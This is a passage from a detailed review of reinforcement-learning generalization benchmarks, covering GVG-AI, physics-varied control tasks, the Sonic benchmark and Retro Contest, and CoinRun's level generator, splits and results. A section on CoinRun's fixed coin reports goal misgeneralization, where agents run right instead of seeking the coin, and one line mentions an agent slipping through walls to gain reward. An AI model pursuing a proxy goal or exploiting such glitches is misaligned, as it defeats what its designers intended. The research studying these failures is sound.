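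The adaptive method didn't always help. In *Boulderdash*, the agents stopped winning once the difficulty reached about 0.2, so they never practiced on hard levels. Transfer to human-designed levels wasn't always poor. In *Solarfox*, agents trained at full difficulty averaged 32 points on generated levels and between 22 and 44 on the human-designed ones.

This study directly inspired two of the Procgen games, Miner and Leaper. Cobbe and colleagues also mentioned its adaptive difficulty as a way to train more efficiently, but left it out of CoinRun for simplicity. In OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, they wrote that the GVG-AI agents performed poorly at difficulty settings they had not seen in training. That is true of some agents, but *Zelda* agents trained only at difficulty 0.5 scored 4.00 at difficulty 1, more than agents trained at difficulty 1 for the same number of steps.

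Agents trained on generated levels got a new level in every episode, so Justesen and colleagues also could not measure how many levels are enough to prevent overfitting, a measurement that CoinRun would need.

### Changing the physics

Two other studies from 2018 used control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues modified six standard tasks so that physical properties such as mass, length and friction could vary. The agents received positions and speeds as numbers instead of images.

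Each task has three versions. The default version keeps every property fixed. The random version draws new values from a range around the default in each episode, and the extreme version draws them from outside that range. In Pendulum, for instance, the pendulum's length is 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme version.

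Packer and colleagues counted how often an agent achieved a stated goal, such as walking 20 meters, and combined the results into three scores:

- **Default** is the success rate of agents that train and test on the default version.
- **Interpolation** is the success rate of agents that train and test on the random version.
- **Extrapolation** is the geometric mean of three success rates: from default to random, from default to extreme, and from random to extreme.

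PPO with a simple network averaged 78% on default, 71% on interpolation and 48% on extrapolation across the six tasks. The results varied widely between tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the three scores were 86%, 40% and 10%. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, A2C scored 100% on interpolation and 94% on extrapolation.

The main finding was that ordinary algorithms generalized better than methods designed for the purpose, which is right on the whole but has an important exception. EPOpt, which concentrates training on the episodes where the agent does worst, raised PPO's interpolation score from 71% to 85% and its extrapolation score from 48% to 59%. The gains came from the three tasks in which actions are continuous forces instead of a choice between a few options. Combined with A2C, EPOpt generally failed to learn even the default tasks.

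These scores don't measure a generalization gap. The random version includes settings harder than the default, so a lower score there may reflect difficulty. The extrapolation score also combines results from agents trained on varied physics and agents trained without any variation. Cobbe and colleagues cited the study as a different kind of benchmark. CoinRun is closer to the study's interpolation test, since one generator supplies both the training and test levels.

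In June 2018, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau instead varied the number of training seeds, as in the earlier ball-throwing example, and tested each agent on 100 other seeds. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, about 10 training seeds were enough for good generalization. In CartPole, they found no overfitting when the agent received four numbers describing the cart and the pole, but clear overfitting when it received images.

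They also ran their own version of the randomized-reward test. They divided the possible positions into three zones and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each zone by a random number between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. With one training seed, the CartPole agent learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, it couldn't memorize them all and learned the real task instead, until the researchers randomized every zone. The maze agents had memorized ten times as many levels, so the number of levels at which an agent stops memorizing and learns the task depends on the task and the network.

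Zhang, Ballas and Pineau suspected that simulated tasks need few training seeds because they contain little noise. To test agents on noisier images, they hid photographs and handwritten digits behind a mask. The agent moved a small window to uncover parts of the image and earned a reward for identifying it correctly. Even after training on 10,000 handwritten digits, agents performed better on the training images than on the test images.

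Cobbe and colleagues noted this work's findings that generalization improves with more training seeds and that random rewards can reveal unwanted memorization. Their own experiments focused on the number of levels. One main contribution they listed was the finding that good generalization takes far more training environments than earlier work on transfer had used.

### Too few games for a general answer

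The number of levels an agent needed varied widely across the 2018 studies. Five seeds were enough for throwing a ball into one box, and about 1,000 levels were enough for the basic maze, but 10,000 images of digits were too few. The number differed even between two maze games. In OpenAI's RandomMazes, a sizable gap between training and test performance remained at 20,000 levels. A researcher could not have used any of these results to predict how many levels a new game would need.

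The studies are hard to compare because they used different learning algorithms, networks, observations and measures of success, as well as different tasks. If agents overfit more in one task than in another, the cause could be the task or any of these other differences. Packer and colleagues had complained that there was no common testbed for generalization, but their six tasks didn't use images, so they couldn't show whether an agent had overfit to visual details.

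Cobbe and colleagues wrote that the earlier studies, including their own CoinRun paper, had revealed intriguing trends, but that it was "hard to draw general conclusions from so few environments". They gave this as a reason for building Procgen.

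## The Sonic benchmark and the Retro Contest

OpenAI's first benchmark with separate training and test levels used a commercial game instead of a level generator. In April 2018, the same month as the maze study, *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark made from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a series of 1990s platform games in which a hedgehog runs and jumps past enemies, spikes and springs. Three of the paper's five authors, Christopher Hesse, Oleg Klimov and John Schulman, later wrote the CoinRun paper with Karl Cobbe and Taehoon Kim. In it, they name the Sonic benchmark as their most direct inspiration.

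### Why Sonic

Nichol and colleagues objected that RL researchers tended to "train on the test set" by evaluating agents in the same environments used to train them. In *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a competition based on the benchmark, OpenAI added that this practice favors algorithms that have many hyperparameters and are good at memorization.

They also wanted to study how quickly an agent can learn a new task with the help of earlier ones. Supervised learning already had data sets for this purpose, such as Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. A model can practice on some of the characters and then learn others from a few examples. In RL, studies of transfer had mostly used Atari games or small tasks that researchers made up for each study. Results on made-up tasks were hard to compare, and Atari games differ so much that practice in one may not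 help much in another. Sonic levels are difficult, but they share the same rules and controls.

The benchmark runs on Gym Retro, OpenAI's system for turning old console games into RL environments. For each game, Gym Retro stores snapshots of the console at the start of a level, the memory locations of values such as the score, and rules for rewards and for ending an episode. It replaced Universe, an OpenAI platform from 2016 that ran only in real time and often misread the state of a game from the screen.

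The preliminary release of Gym Retro included 62 Atari games and 30 games for the Sega Genesis, Sonic's console. The Genesis has over 500 times as much memory as the Atari 2600. In May 2018, OpenAI raised the total to over 1,000 games. *Gym Retro* (2018) describes generalizing between different games as harder than generalizing between Sonic levels. OpenAI archived the Gym Retro code in May 2026, but Poliquin (2026) maintains a version of it called Stable Retro.

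### 58 levels and a reward for moving right

The levels come from *Sonic The Hedgehog*, *Sonic The Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*. Each game consists of zones with their own scenery and objects, and most zones have two or three acts with different layouts. Nichol and colleagues counted each act as a level. They excluded acts that contained only a boss fight or didn't suit their reward, which left 58 levels.

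The Sonic benchmark has 47 training levels and 11 test levels. Each test level is one act from a randomly chosen zone that has more than one act. For example, Act 2 of Green Hill Zone is a test level, and Acts 1 and 3 are training levels. An agent therefore sees mostly familiar objects and textures in the test levels, but in new arrangements.

The agent sees the screen in color and chooses a combination of buttons 15 times a second. An episode ends when Sonic finishes the level or loses a life, or after 4,500 timesteps, which is about five minutes. Moving right earns points and moving left loses them, on a scale that makes reaching the end of any level worth 9,000. An agent that finishes at timestep t also gets a bonus for speed:

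Return = 9,000 + 1,000 · (1 − t/4,500).

An agent that finishes a level in one minute (900 timesteps) scores 9,800 points out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. One that dies halfway through scores 4,500.

This reward gives an agent frequent feedback, but it can be misleading. In Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, the path doubles back, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get through the detour. When training their own agents, Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded only progress beyond the farthest point reached in the episode and did not penalize going back. The agents still had to discover when to turn around. One PPO agent also found a way to slip through a level's walls to get farther right.

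### A million timesteps of practice

The protocol has four steps:

1. Researchers train an agent on the 47 training levels for as long as they like, or not at all.
2. The agent plays each test level for 1 million timesteps, or about 18 hours of game time, and can keep learning as it plays. It can't carry anything it learns from one test level to another.
3. The researchers average the return over all the episodes on a level, including the earliest ones.
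4. They average the results for the 11 levels.

Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than a zero-shot test, which allows no practice on the new levels, but harder than one with unlimited practice. With unlimited practice, an agent could learn each test level from scratch, so its prior knowledge would hardly matter. They chose a limit of 1 million timesteps because existing algorithms could make some progress in that time.

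Two different agents can get the same score under this protocol. Suppose each plays 250 episodes of 4,000 timesteps on a test level. One scores 3,000 points in every episode because it learned something useful on the training levels but learns nothing on the test level. The other starts at zero and improves steadily to 6,000. Both get a score of 3,000, though a zero-shot test would easily tell them apart.

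### The baseline scores

Nichol and colleagues tested PPO and Rainbow with and without joint training, in which a single network trains on all 47 training levels before the test. They also tested JERK, a scripted method that doesn't use deep learning. Four people practiced on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

| Player | Practice on training levels | Average score over the test | Score at the end |
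|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | None | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, jointly trained | Yes | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO, jointly trained | Yes | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438 | – |

People scored more than twice as high as the best agent, with one hour on each test level instead of 18.

Joint training more than doubled PPO's score, and Nichol and colleagues conclude that it clearly transferred some useful information to the test levels. The evidence is much weaker for Rainbow, whose average score rose by only 8%. By the end of the test, Rainbow scored about 3,700 with or without joint training, so joint training gave it a small early advantage at best.

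PPO's improvement from joint training was also uneven across levels. On Act 2 of Green Hill Zone, its score rose from 2,478 to 8,769, above the human average of 8,166. That level accounts for about 35% of the total gain. On Act 3 of Star Light Zone, its score fell from 2,134 to 1,445.

With only 11 test levels, such differences make it hard to rank the algorithms. Jointly trained PPO beat ordinary Rainbow by 379 points on average, but it scored higher on only six of the 11 levels. Treating the levels as a random sample of Sonic levels gives that lead a standard error of about 300 points, so a different set of 11 could have put Rainbow ahead.

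### JERK, which doesn't look at the screen

JERK stands for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge". It uses the rewards to decide what to do and ignores the screen completely. It explores like this:

1. It holds the right button for 100 timesteps (about seven seconds), with occasional jumps.
2. If this earns no additional reward, it goes left for 70 timesteps, jumping from time to time, and then tries going right again.
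3. When the episode ends, it finds the moment at which the total reward was highest and stores all the actions up to that point.

Before each new episode, JERK either explores again or replays the stored sequence with the best average reward. Once it has a stored sequence, the probability of a replay after T of the 1 million timesteps is

0.25 + T/1,000,000,

up to a maximum of 1. It therefore replays a sequence in about a quarter of the early episodes and three quarters of those at the halfway point. In the last quarter of the test, it stops exploring.

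JERK resembles the Brute, the Atari algorithm that stored and replayed action sequences. To discourage such methods, the Sonic benchmark includes a form of sticky actions, in which each new action has a 25% chance of starting one frame late. But a frame lasts only a sixtieth of a second, and the delays don't build up. JERK holds its buttons down for much longer than one frame, so many of its sequences probably still work with a few late starts. It also keeps a running average of the reward from each sequence, so if a sequence worked only once by luck, its average falls when it is replayed.

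JERK outscored plain PPO on seven of the 11 test levels. On three of them (Hydrocity Act 1, Metropolis Act 3 and Star Light Act 3), it beat every learning agent, including the jointly trained ones. Nichol and colleagues attribute its advantage over PPO to its perfect memory and an exploration strategy tailored to Sonic. That strategy sometimes fails badly, as on Act 1 of Lava Reef Zone, where JERK scored 267 points.

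One contestant in the later competition spent most of it improving JERK. In *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), the contestant reports that the unmodified script scored higher than a few trial runs of PPO and Rainbow on the contest's levels. On the one level that contestants could watch, the script got stuck at a spring and went back and forth until time ran out. It also stood still whenever a stored sequence ended before the episode did. Making it run to the right instead raised the best score from 4,069 to 4,308.

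An agent can therefore score 1,904 on the Sonic benchmark without seeing any enemies. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that tricks specific to Sonic might outperform general methods. They also warned that mastering a level involves some memorization, so an algorithm that memorizes quickly could do well on the benchmark and badly on other tasks.

### When more training stopped helping

For joint training, Nichol and colleagues ran 188 copies of the games at once, four for each of the 47 training levels, and averaged the updates so that every level influenced the network equally. PPO's training scores plateaued only after hundreds of millions of timesteps.

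During joint training, Nichol and colleagues repeatedly tested the network on the 11 test levels, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning for the usual 1 million timesteps on each level. The fine-tuned scores stopped improving after about 50 million timesteps of joint training, although the network was still getting better at the training levels. The researchers suggest that it began to overfit at this point. Zero-shot scores improved little after the first few million timesteps.

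Most of the joint training therefore taught the network things that were useful only on the training levels.

When OpenAI released CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues summarized these results by writing that Sonic agents were "great at the training levels" but did poorly on the test levels without fine-tuning. The first claim is generous, because jointly trained PPO finished with an average score of 5,084 on the training levels, scoring above 9,000 on nine of them and below 3,000 on 16. Many Sonic levels were too hard for the agent even after extensive practice, so a low score on a test level could reflect either poor generalization or a difficult level.

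### The Retro Contest

OpenAI opened the benchmark to the public with the Retro Contest, which ran from April 5 to June 5, 2018. Contestants could train their agents on any data. OpenAI then ran each agent for 1 million timesteps on Sonic levels it had made for the contest. According to *Retro Contest: Results* (2018), 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions, and OpenAI ran 4,448 evaluations, or about 20 for each team that submitted.

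The public leaderboard used five levels that OpenAI staff had made with a level editor and considered low in quality. After each submission, a team received its score and a video of its agent on one of the levels. Teams could use this feedback to tune their algorithms to the five levels, even if the agents started fresh each time. OpenAI therefore used 11 new levels by skilled designers for the final. It tested the latest submissions from the top ten entrants three times on each level. The ranking changed only slightly, so the leading teams had probably not tuned their algorithms too closely to the leaderboard levels.

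The table compares the top three teams with OpenAI's own baselines on the final levels.

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | PPO, jointly trained | 4,692 |
| mistake | Rainbow, no joint training | 4,446 |
| aborg | PPO, jointly trained | 4,430 |
| OpenAI baseline | PPO, jointly trained | 4,070 |
| OpenAI baseline | Rainbow, jointly trained | 3,843 |
| OpenAI baseline | Rainbow, no joint training | 3,498 |

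Dharmaraja, a team of six from Alibaba and Nanjing University, beat the best baseline by 15% but scored less than half the maximum. The team gave its agent color images, more button combinations and an extra reward for reaching screens it had not seen. Aborg was a solo entry by Alexandre Borghi, who added training levels from Sonic games for two other consoles and adjusted the learning rate to stabilize the start of fine-tuning.

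Although the contest was about transfer, the second-place agent started from scratch on every test level. The two students on the team, called mistake, had found that joint training hurt their agent. They added a layer to the Rainbow network and tuned several settings, which raised its score by 948 points over OpenAI's plain Rainbow. OpenAI's jointly trained PPO beat the same baseline by only 572 points. An agent with no earlier practice could thus beat almost every agent that had some, if it learned fast enough during the million timesteps.

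OpenAI was pleased that the winners had used general machine-learning methods instead of tricks specific to Sonic, and concluded that "one can't cheat through this problem". But it was surprised that some of the top entries were just tuned versions of its baselines. It had hoped that a contest might overturn the consensus about which methods work best, but the leading approaches were not radically different from its own. It planned another contest within a few months, hoping that more unusual ideas would succeed.

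### From hand-made to generated levels

OpenAI explained the move to generated levels most directly when it released Procgen. In *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), it recalled learning how hard generalization was from running the Retro Contest, where agents kept failing to generalize from the limited training data. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in the Procgen paper that agents had struggled with the few available training levels and that "progress was hard to measure". They presented CoinRun's large sets of generated levels as the answer to this concern.

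This explanation came with hindsight. In April 2018, Nichol and colleagues listed several possible weaknesses of their benchmark but did not include the number of levels. The results do support this explanation. In the maze study, agents trained on 100 levels of a far simpler game still did much worse on new levels, so 47 Sonic levels were probably far too few. Researchers couldn't check this by training on 500 or 5,000 levels, because Sega's designers had never made that many. Borghi had to get more from other consoles, and OpenAI needed skilled designers to make 11 new ones for the final.

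The shortage of levels also caused two measurement problems that a level generator avoids. A single level, Green Hill Act 2, could change the ranking of two algorithms, and scores from different sets of levels weren't comparable. OpenAI's plain Rainbow baseline averaged 2,749 on the original test levels and 3,498 on those in the contest final.

Agents also couldn't master many of the Sonic levels they trained on, and more levels would not have fixed this. Cobbe and colleagues therefore made CoinRun a platform game too, but a much simpler one, so that existing algorithms could learn to play all its levels almost perfectly given enough training levels and time. They also dropped the million timesteps of practice and tested their agents zero-shot.

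## CoinRun: the game, its level generator and its split

OpenAI released CoinRun six months after the Retro Contest ended. In the paper, Cobbe and colleagues say they built it because they saw a need for more measures that keep training and test environments apart. They note that agents that have mastered ten levels of a game "often fail catastrophically" on the eleventh, while people adapt easily to such a small change. They also wanted a measure that researchers could use day to day to check whether a network or training method improved generalization.

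In OpenAI's announcement, Cobbe and colleagues make the same case. They report that regularization, which RL researchers had seldom used, helped in CoinRun, and they conclude in a footnote that OpenAI's own earlier policies "were overfitting to particular MDPs" (Markov decision processes).

Both texts cite generalization and benchmarking as motivations, and neither cites safety. Safety researchers later became interested in the game because of where the coin is placed.

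### The rules

The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles between them. The episode ends when the character touches an obstacle, reaches the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 timesteps. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin.

CoinRun rewards an agent only for collecting the coin, so the agent's average return divided by the coin's value is the share of levels it solved. An agent that dies just short of the coin gets zero, the same as one that dies at the first obstacle. The Sonic benchmark, by contrast, rewarded agents for any progress to the right.

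At each timestep, the agent receives a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The view stays centered on the character.

A single image shows where the character is but not how fast it is moving. A character in midair, for instance, could be rising or falling. Cobbe and colleagues note that an agent has to know its velocity to play optimally, so they painted two small squares in the upper left corner of each image, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical.

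Two common alternatives to the painted squares were frame stacking, which gives the network several recent images at once, and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one timestep to the next. Agents learned adequately with all three methods, but fastest with the squares. The alternatives led to similar patterns of results, with lower performance on new levels. A CoinRun score therefore depends partly on how the agent gets its velocity, and two algorithms are comparable only if they get it in the same way. Procgen later dropped the squares.

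### From a seed to a level

The generator first uses the seed to pick a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, each with equal probability. The difficulty then influences several further random choices:

- the number of sections in the level
- the length and height of each section
- how often obstacles appear

The difficulty setting changes the probabilities used to generate a level, so it doesn't fix how hard the finished level will be. For example, if obstacles were twice as likely at difficulty 3 as at difficulty 1, a level generated at difficulty 3 could still be fairly empty, and two levels with the same setting could look quite different.

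Cobbe and colleagues found that mixing difficulties in this way gives the agent a useful curriculum, in which it learns easy levels before hard ones without anyone having to put them in that order. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and the only reward is at the end of the level, so it is most likely to find its first coins on short levels with few obstacles. What it learns there helps it get further on the harder ones.

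Justesen and colleagues adapted the difficulty to the agent's current skill, but CoinRun's level generator uses fixed odds. This helps a benchmark because if the difficulty followed the agent's skill, two agents would train on different mixes of levels, and it would be harder to tell why one generalized better.

Small training sets can still differ by chance. A set of 100 levels has about 33 at each difficulty on average, but it could easily have 25 or 42 easy ones. Cobbe and colleagues repeated their experiment on how performance depends on the number of levels five times, with newly generated training sets, so no single unusual set decided the result.

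### Why the game had to be solvable

CoinRun was as learnable as Cobbe and colleagues had intended. An agent using the better of two networks solved about 98% of the test levels after training on a new level in every episode.

That agent serves as a control. Suppose a second agent with the same network trains for the same number of timesteps on only 500 levels, then solves far fewer of the test levels. The game can't be too hard for the network, because the first agent mastered it, and both agents had the same amount of practice. The remaining difference is the variety of the training levels, whose effect the experiment was meant to measure.

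In the announcement, Cobbe and colleagues said that CoinRun strikes "a desirable balance in complexity". Results from a simple game may not hold for complex ones. Cobbe and colleagues believed that the lessons from CoinRun would carry over, but they listed the relationship between a game's complexity and the number of levels an agent needs as a question for future research.

### The training sets

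Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents, each on a fixed set of levels. The sets had 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels. They trained a ninth agent on levels generated from random seeds, with a seed drawn for every episode from the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) available.

An agent with a fixed set of levels played one picked at random from that set in each episode. Every agent trained for 256M timesteps, so an agent with fewer levels played each of them more often. In the announcement, Cobbe and colleagues estimate that the ninth agent saw roughly 2 million levels. If the other agents also played about 2 million episodes, dividing 2 million by the size of an agent's set gives the average number of plays per level. The last column of the table shows how many of 10,000 test episodes would, on average, use a seed the agent had trained on.

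| Training levels | Plays of each level | Expected repeats in 10,000 test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 0.001 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 0.009 |
| 16,000 | 125 | 0.04 |
| New level every episode | 1 | 4.7 |

The announcement gives a higher range for the fixed sets, "thousands to millions of times" per level. That can't be right for the largest set, since 2 million episodes over 16,000 levels average only 125 per level.

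### How much the two sets overlap

The test program doesn't check whether a level appeared in training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues explain in the notes accompanying the code that they left this check out because the chance of a test level matching a training level is negligible.

The arithmetic mostly supports them. If an agent has trained on n different seeds and then plays T test episodes with seeds drawn at random, the expected number of repeats is

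T · n / 2³².

For an agent trained on 500 levels, one of those levels would reappear, on average, about once in every 860 runs of the full 10,000-episode test.

The same formula gives 4.7 for the agent that saw 2 million levels. Cobbe and colleagues write that this agent doesn't encounter any test levels until test time, but the chance of that is only about 1%. The announcement also says this agent saw each level exactly once, although 2 million random draws from 2³² seeds should include about 470 repeats.

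None of this meaningfully affects the results, because five familiar levels out of 10,000 can change the success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. That is much smaller than the sampling error from 10,000 episodes, which is about 0.3 points at a success rate of 90%.

The calculation counts seeds, though, and two seeds can produce nearly the same level. This is most likely at difficulty 1, if the levels there are short and have few obstacles. The test is still fair with these near-duplicates, although easier, because the agent is supposed to do well on the levels the generator typically produces. But they would make the test score a less accurate measure of how agents handle unfamiliar layouts.

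### The test levels

The test is zero-shot, so a CoinRun agent learns nothing from the 10,000 test episodes. At about 100 timesteps each, they take about 1 million timesteps in total. A Sonic agent could practice for that long on a single test level.

The source of the test levels changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on all three difficulties but tested them only on high-difficulty levels, to get "a more discriminative signal". Nearly every decent agent clears the easy levels, so the hard ones better distinguish good agents from very good ones.

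But the generalization gap is misleading if the test set is harder than the training set. For example, an agent might solve 100% of levels at difficulty 1, 95% at difficulty 2 and 75% at difficulty 3, whether or not it has seen them before. It would average 90% on training levels spread evenly across the three difficulties and 75% on a test set of difficulty 3 levels. The 15-point gap would suggest overfitting, even though the agent hasn't overfit at all.

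For the version published at the ICML conference in 2019, Cobbe and colleagues drew the training and test levels from the same distribution, so a gap between training and test scores indicates overfitting. The published scores are consistent with the two sets of levels being equally hard. With the better network, the agent that got a new level every episode solved 98.1% of levels in training and 98.3% in the test.

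The released code still follows the first version. According to its notes, the test command samples only from high-difficulty levels, which alone should make scores somewhat lower than those in the published table.

### A shared set of 500 levels

In the announcement, Cobbe and colleagues proposed one set of 500 training levels as a common benchmark and invited other researchers to train on it and compare test scores directly. They chose 500 because their baseline agents struggled to generalize from so few levels, which leaves new methods plenty of room to improve.

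Training every method on the same 500 levels removes one source of luck from the comparison, but it creates a risk that Whiteson and colleagues had warned about in 2011. If many researchers tune their methods on one set, the methods may end up suited to those particular levels. Random test levels don't fully protect against this, because a method could be unusually good at learning from that one set. The code has a separate "set seed" that determines which levels go into the training set, so a researcher can change it and check whether a method still wins with a different 500.

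### A coin that never moves

A split between training and test seeds can only reveal failures that involve something that varies between seeds. The coin is always at the far right of the level, so the split can't reveal a failure that would only appear if the coin were somewhere else.

A policy that goes to the coin and one that goes as far right as it can collect the same reward on every level the generator can make, provided they are equally good at avoiding obstacles. Their training scores, test scores and generalization gaps are therefore equal. Even training on all 4.3 billion seeds would give an agent no reason to prefer the coin. On levels too long to fit in the view, the coin isn't visible at the start, so going right is the sensible first move for both policies.

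In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to seek the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

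They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They argued that it could be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, and that training a system on the right objective doesn't guarantee the system will pursue it.

The success rate on moved coins needs a baseline, because an agent running right will hit many coins by accident. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, while a script that only moves and jumps to the right got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible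 one, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

Experiments with varied training levels make it unlikely that agents score low on changed levels because those levels are harder. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a study from DeepMind, replicated the failure and then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. That agent could find coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one. In the recordings in *coinrun videos*, an agent trained with the coin only at the end dodges monsters, passes the coin and waits at the end until time runs out, while one trained with the wider range of positions collects the coin.

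Cobbe and colleagues were testing whether agents could handle new layouts. The coin's fixed position doesn't interfere with that test, so it would be unfair to call it a mistake. They defined the task as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level", and running right accomplishes that. Their harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins around each level, so running right isn't enough. The fixed position matters only if someone takes a high test score as evidence that the agent is seeking the coin.

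*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines theoretically what it would take for training to rule out the wrong goal. It considers a training set in which a fraction α of the levels can distinguish the true goal from a substitute such as "go right". It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training stops within ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues only the substitute can still meet this stopping condition, because it loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level and therefore at most α on average.

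In CoinRun α is zero, so an agent can be trained perfectly and still learn the wrong goal. In the experiment with 2% random coins, α was at most 0.02, and an agent could have ignored the coin and still come within 2% of the best score, but most of the time it didn't ignore it. The theorem describes what training permits, but what an agent learns also depends on which policies are easier for its network to find.

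Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the goal has high regret on the levels that reveal this, so it trains on them more. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments with grid mazes, where a mouse must find cheese that is usually in one corner, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they also failed sometimes.

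The guarantee covers only levels that the training method can reach. A regret-based method searching CoinRun's seeds would never find a level with the coin in the middle, because no seed produces one, so Langosco and colleagues had to modify the generator to make one.

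## CoinRun's release results

Cobbe and colleagues ran the main CoinRun experiment, with its nine training sets and five repeats, on two neural networks. Every agent trained with PPO for 256M timesteps.

In each round of training, 256 copies of the game ran in parallel for 256 timesteps each, producing 65,536 timesteps of play. PPO made three passes over this data, splitting it into eight batches each time and updating the network after every batch. Over the full training run, each agent went through about 3,900 rounds and 94,000 updates.

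### Two networks

Both networks are convolutional. Each layer applies filters to the output of the previous layer, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

The first network, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers. It comes from the 2015 *Nature* paper that presented the deep Q-network, and it was a standard choice for games. The second, IMPALA-CNN, comes from the 2018 paper on the IMPALA learning algorithm and has 15 convolutional layers arranged in three blocks. Its residual connections add the input of a group of layers to that group's output, so the layers only need to learn a correction to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train. PPO trained both networks on CoinRun, so only the architecture differed.

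It wasn't obvious that the deeper network would generalize better. A network with more capacity can learn more complicated skills, but it can also memorize more levels.

### How many levels an agent needs

The table shows the percentage of levels solved, as reported in the version of the paper that Cobbe and colleagues published at ICML in 2019. In that version, the training and test levels come from the same distribution. The last column comes from the first version, which tested agents only on high-difficulty levels. The training scores are identical in both versions, so the two test scores evidently belong to the same agents.

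| Training levels | Network | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap | Hard new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Nature-CNN | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.4 | 36.6 |
| 500 | IMPALA-CNN | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 54.8 |
| 16,000 | Nature-CNN | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.6 | 70.3 |
| 16,000 | IMPALA-CNN | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.2 | 94.4 |

Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 levels solved nearly every training level but failed on 20% to 30% of new ones. Most of those failures were on hard levels. A third of the levels in the published test have the highest difficulty setting. If the first version used the same test levels, the Nature-CNN agents must have solved about 87% of the easier levels and 37% of the hard ones, and the IMPALA-CNN agents about 93% and 55%.

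The first version's scores give a fuller picture of how performance changes with the number of levels.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, hard new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, hard new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 99.4 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 66.4 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 43.3 | 97.8 | 78.7 |
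| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

Subtracting test scores from training scores would overstate the overfitting, because the test levels are harder than the training levels. The agents trained on unlimited levels are a better comparison, because their scores on hard levels show what each network could learn in 256M timesteps. A Nature-CNN agent trained on 16,000 levels scored about seven points below its unlimited counterpart, and an IMPALA-CNN agent scored about one point below. Cobbe and colleagues describe overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

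Nature-CNN's training score fell from 99.5% with 100 levels to 88.9% with 8,000. With unlimited levels, it solved 90.9% of those it met in training, which reflects its general skill at the game. Its near-perfect scores on small sets must therefore have come partly from learning those particular levels.

IMPALA-CNN needed far fewer training levels than Nature-CNN to perform as well. After training on 2,000 levels, it solved 78.7% of the hard new ones, slightly more than Nature-CNN solved after training on an unlimited supply. At least for this amount of training, switching to the better network helped more than adding any number of levels.

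IMPALA-CNN's advantage disappeared with 100 training levels, where the two networks solved 30.5% and 30.4% of the hard levels. Scores varied by two or three points between repeats, so this is a tie. The paper's text nevertheless states that IMPALA-CNN agents did better "across all training sets". The deeper network's extra layers apparently help only when it trains on enough different levels.

A score of 30% may also overstate an agent's skill, because an agent pressing random buttons sometimes reaches the coin. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured such an agent on easy levels of Procgen's CoinRun. It averaged 3.28 points out of 10, so it solved about a third of the levels. Random play would probably do worse on the hard levels in the original test, but without a measured baseline, the 100-level agents' full 30% can't be attributed to skill.

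### Larger networks and faster learning

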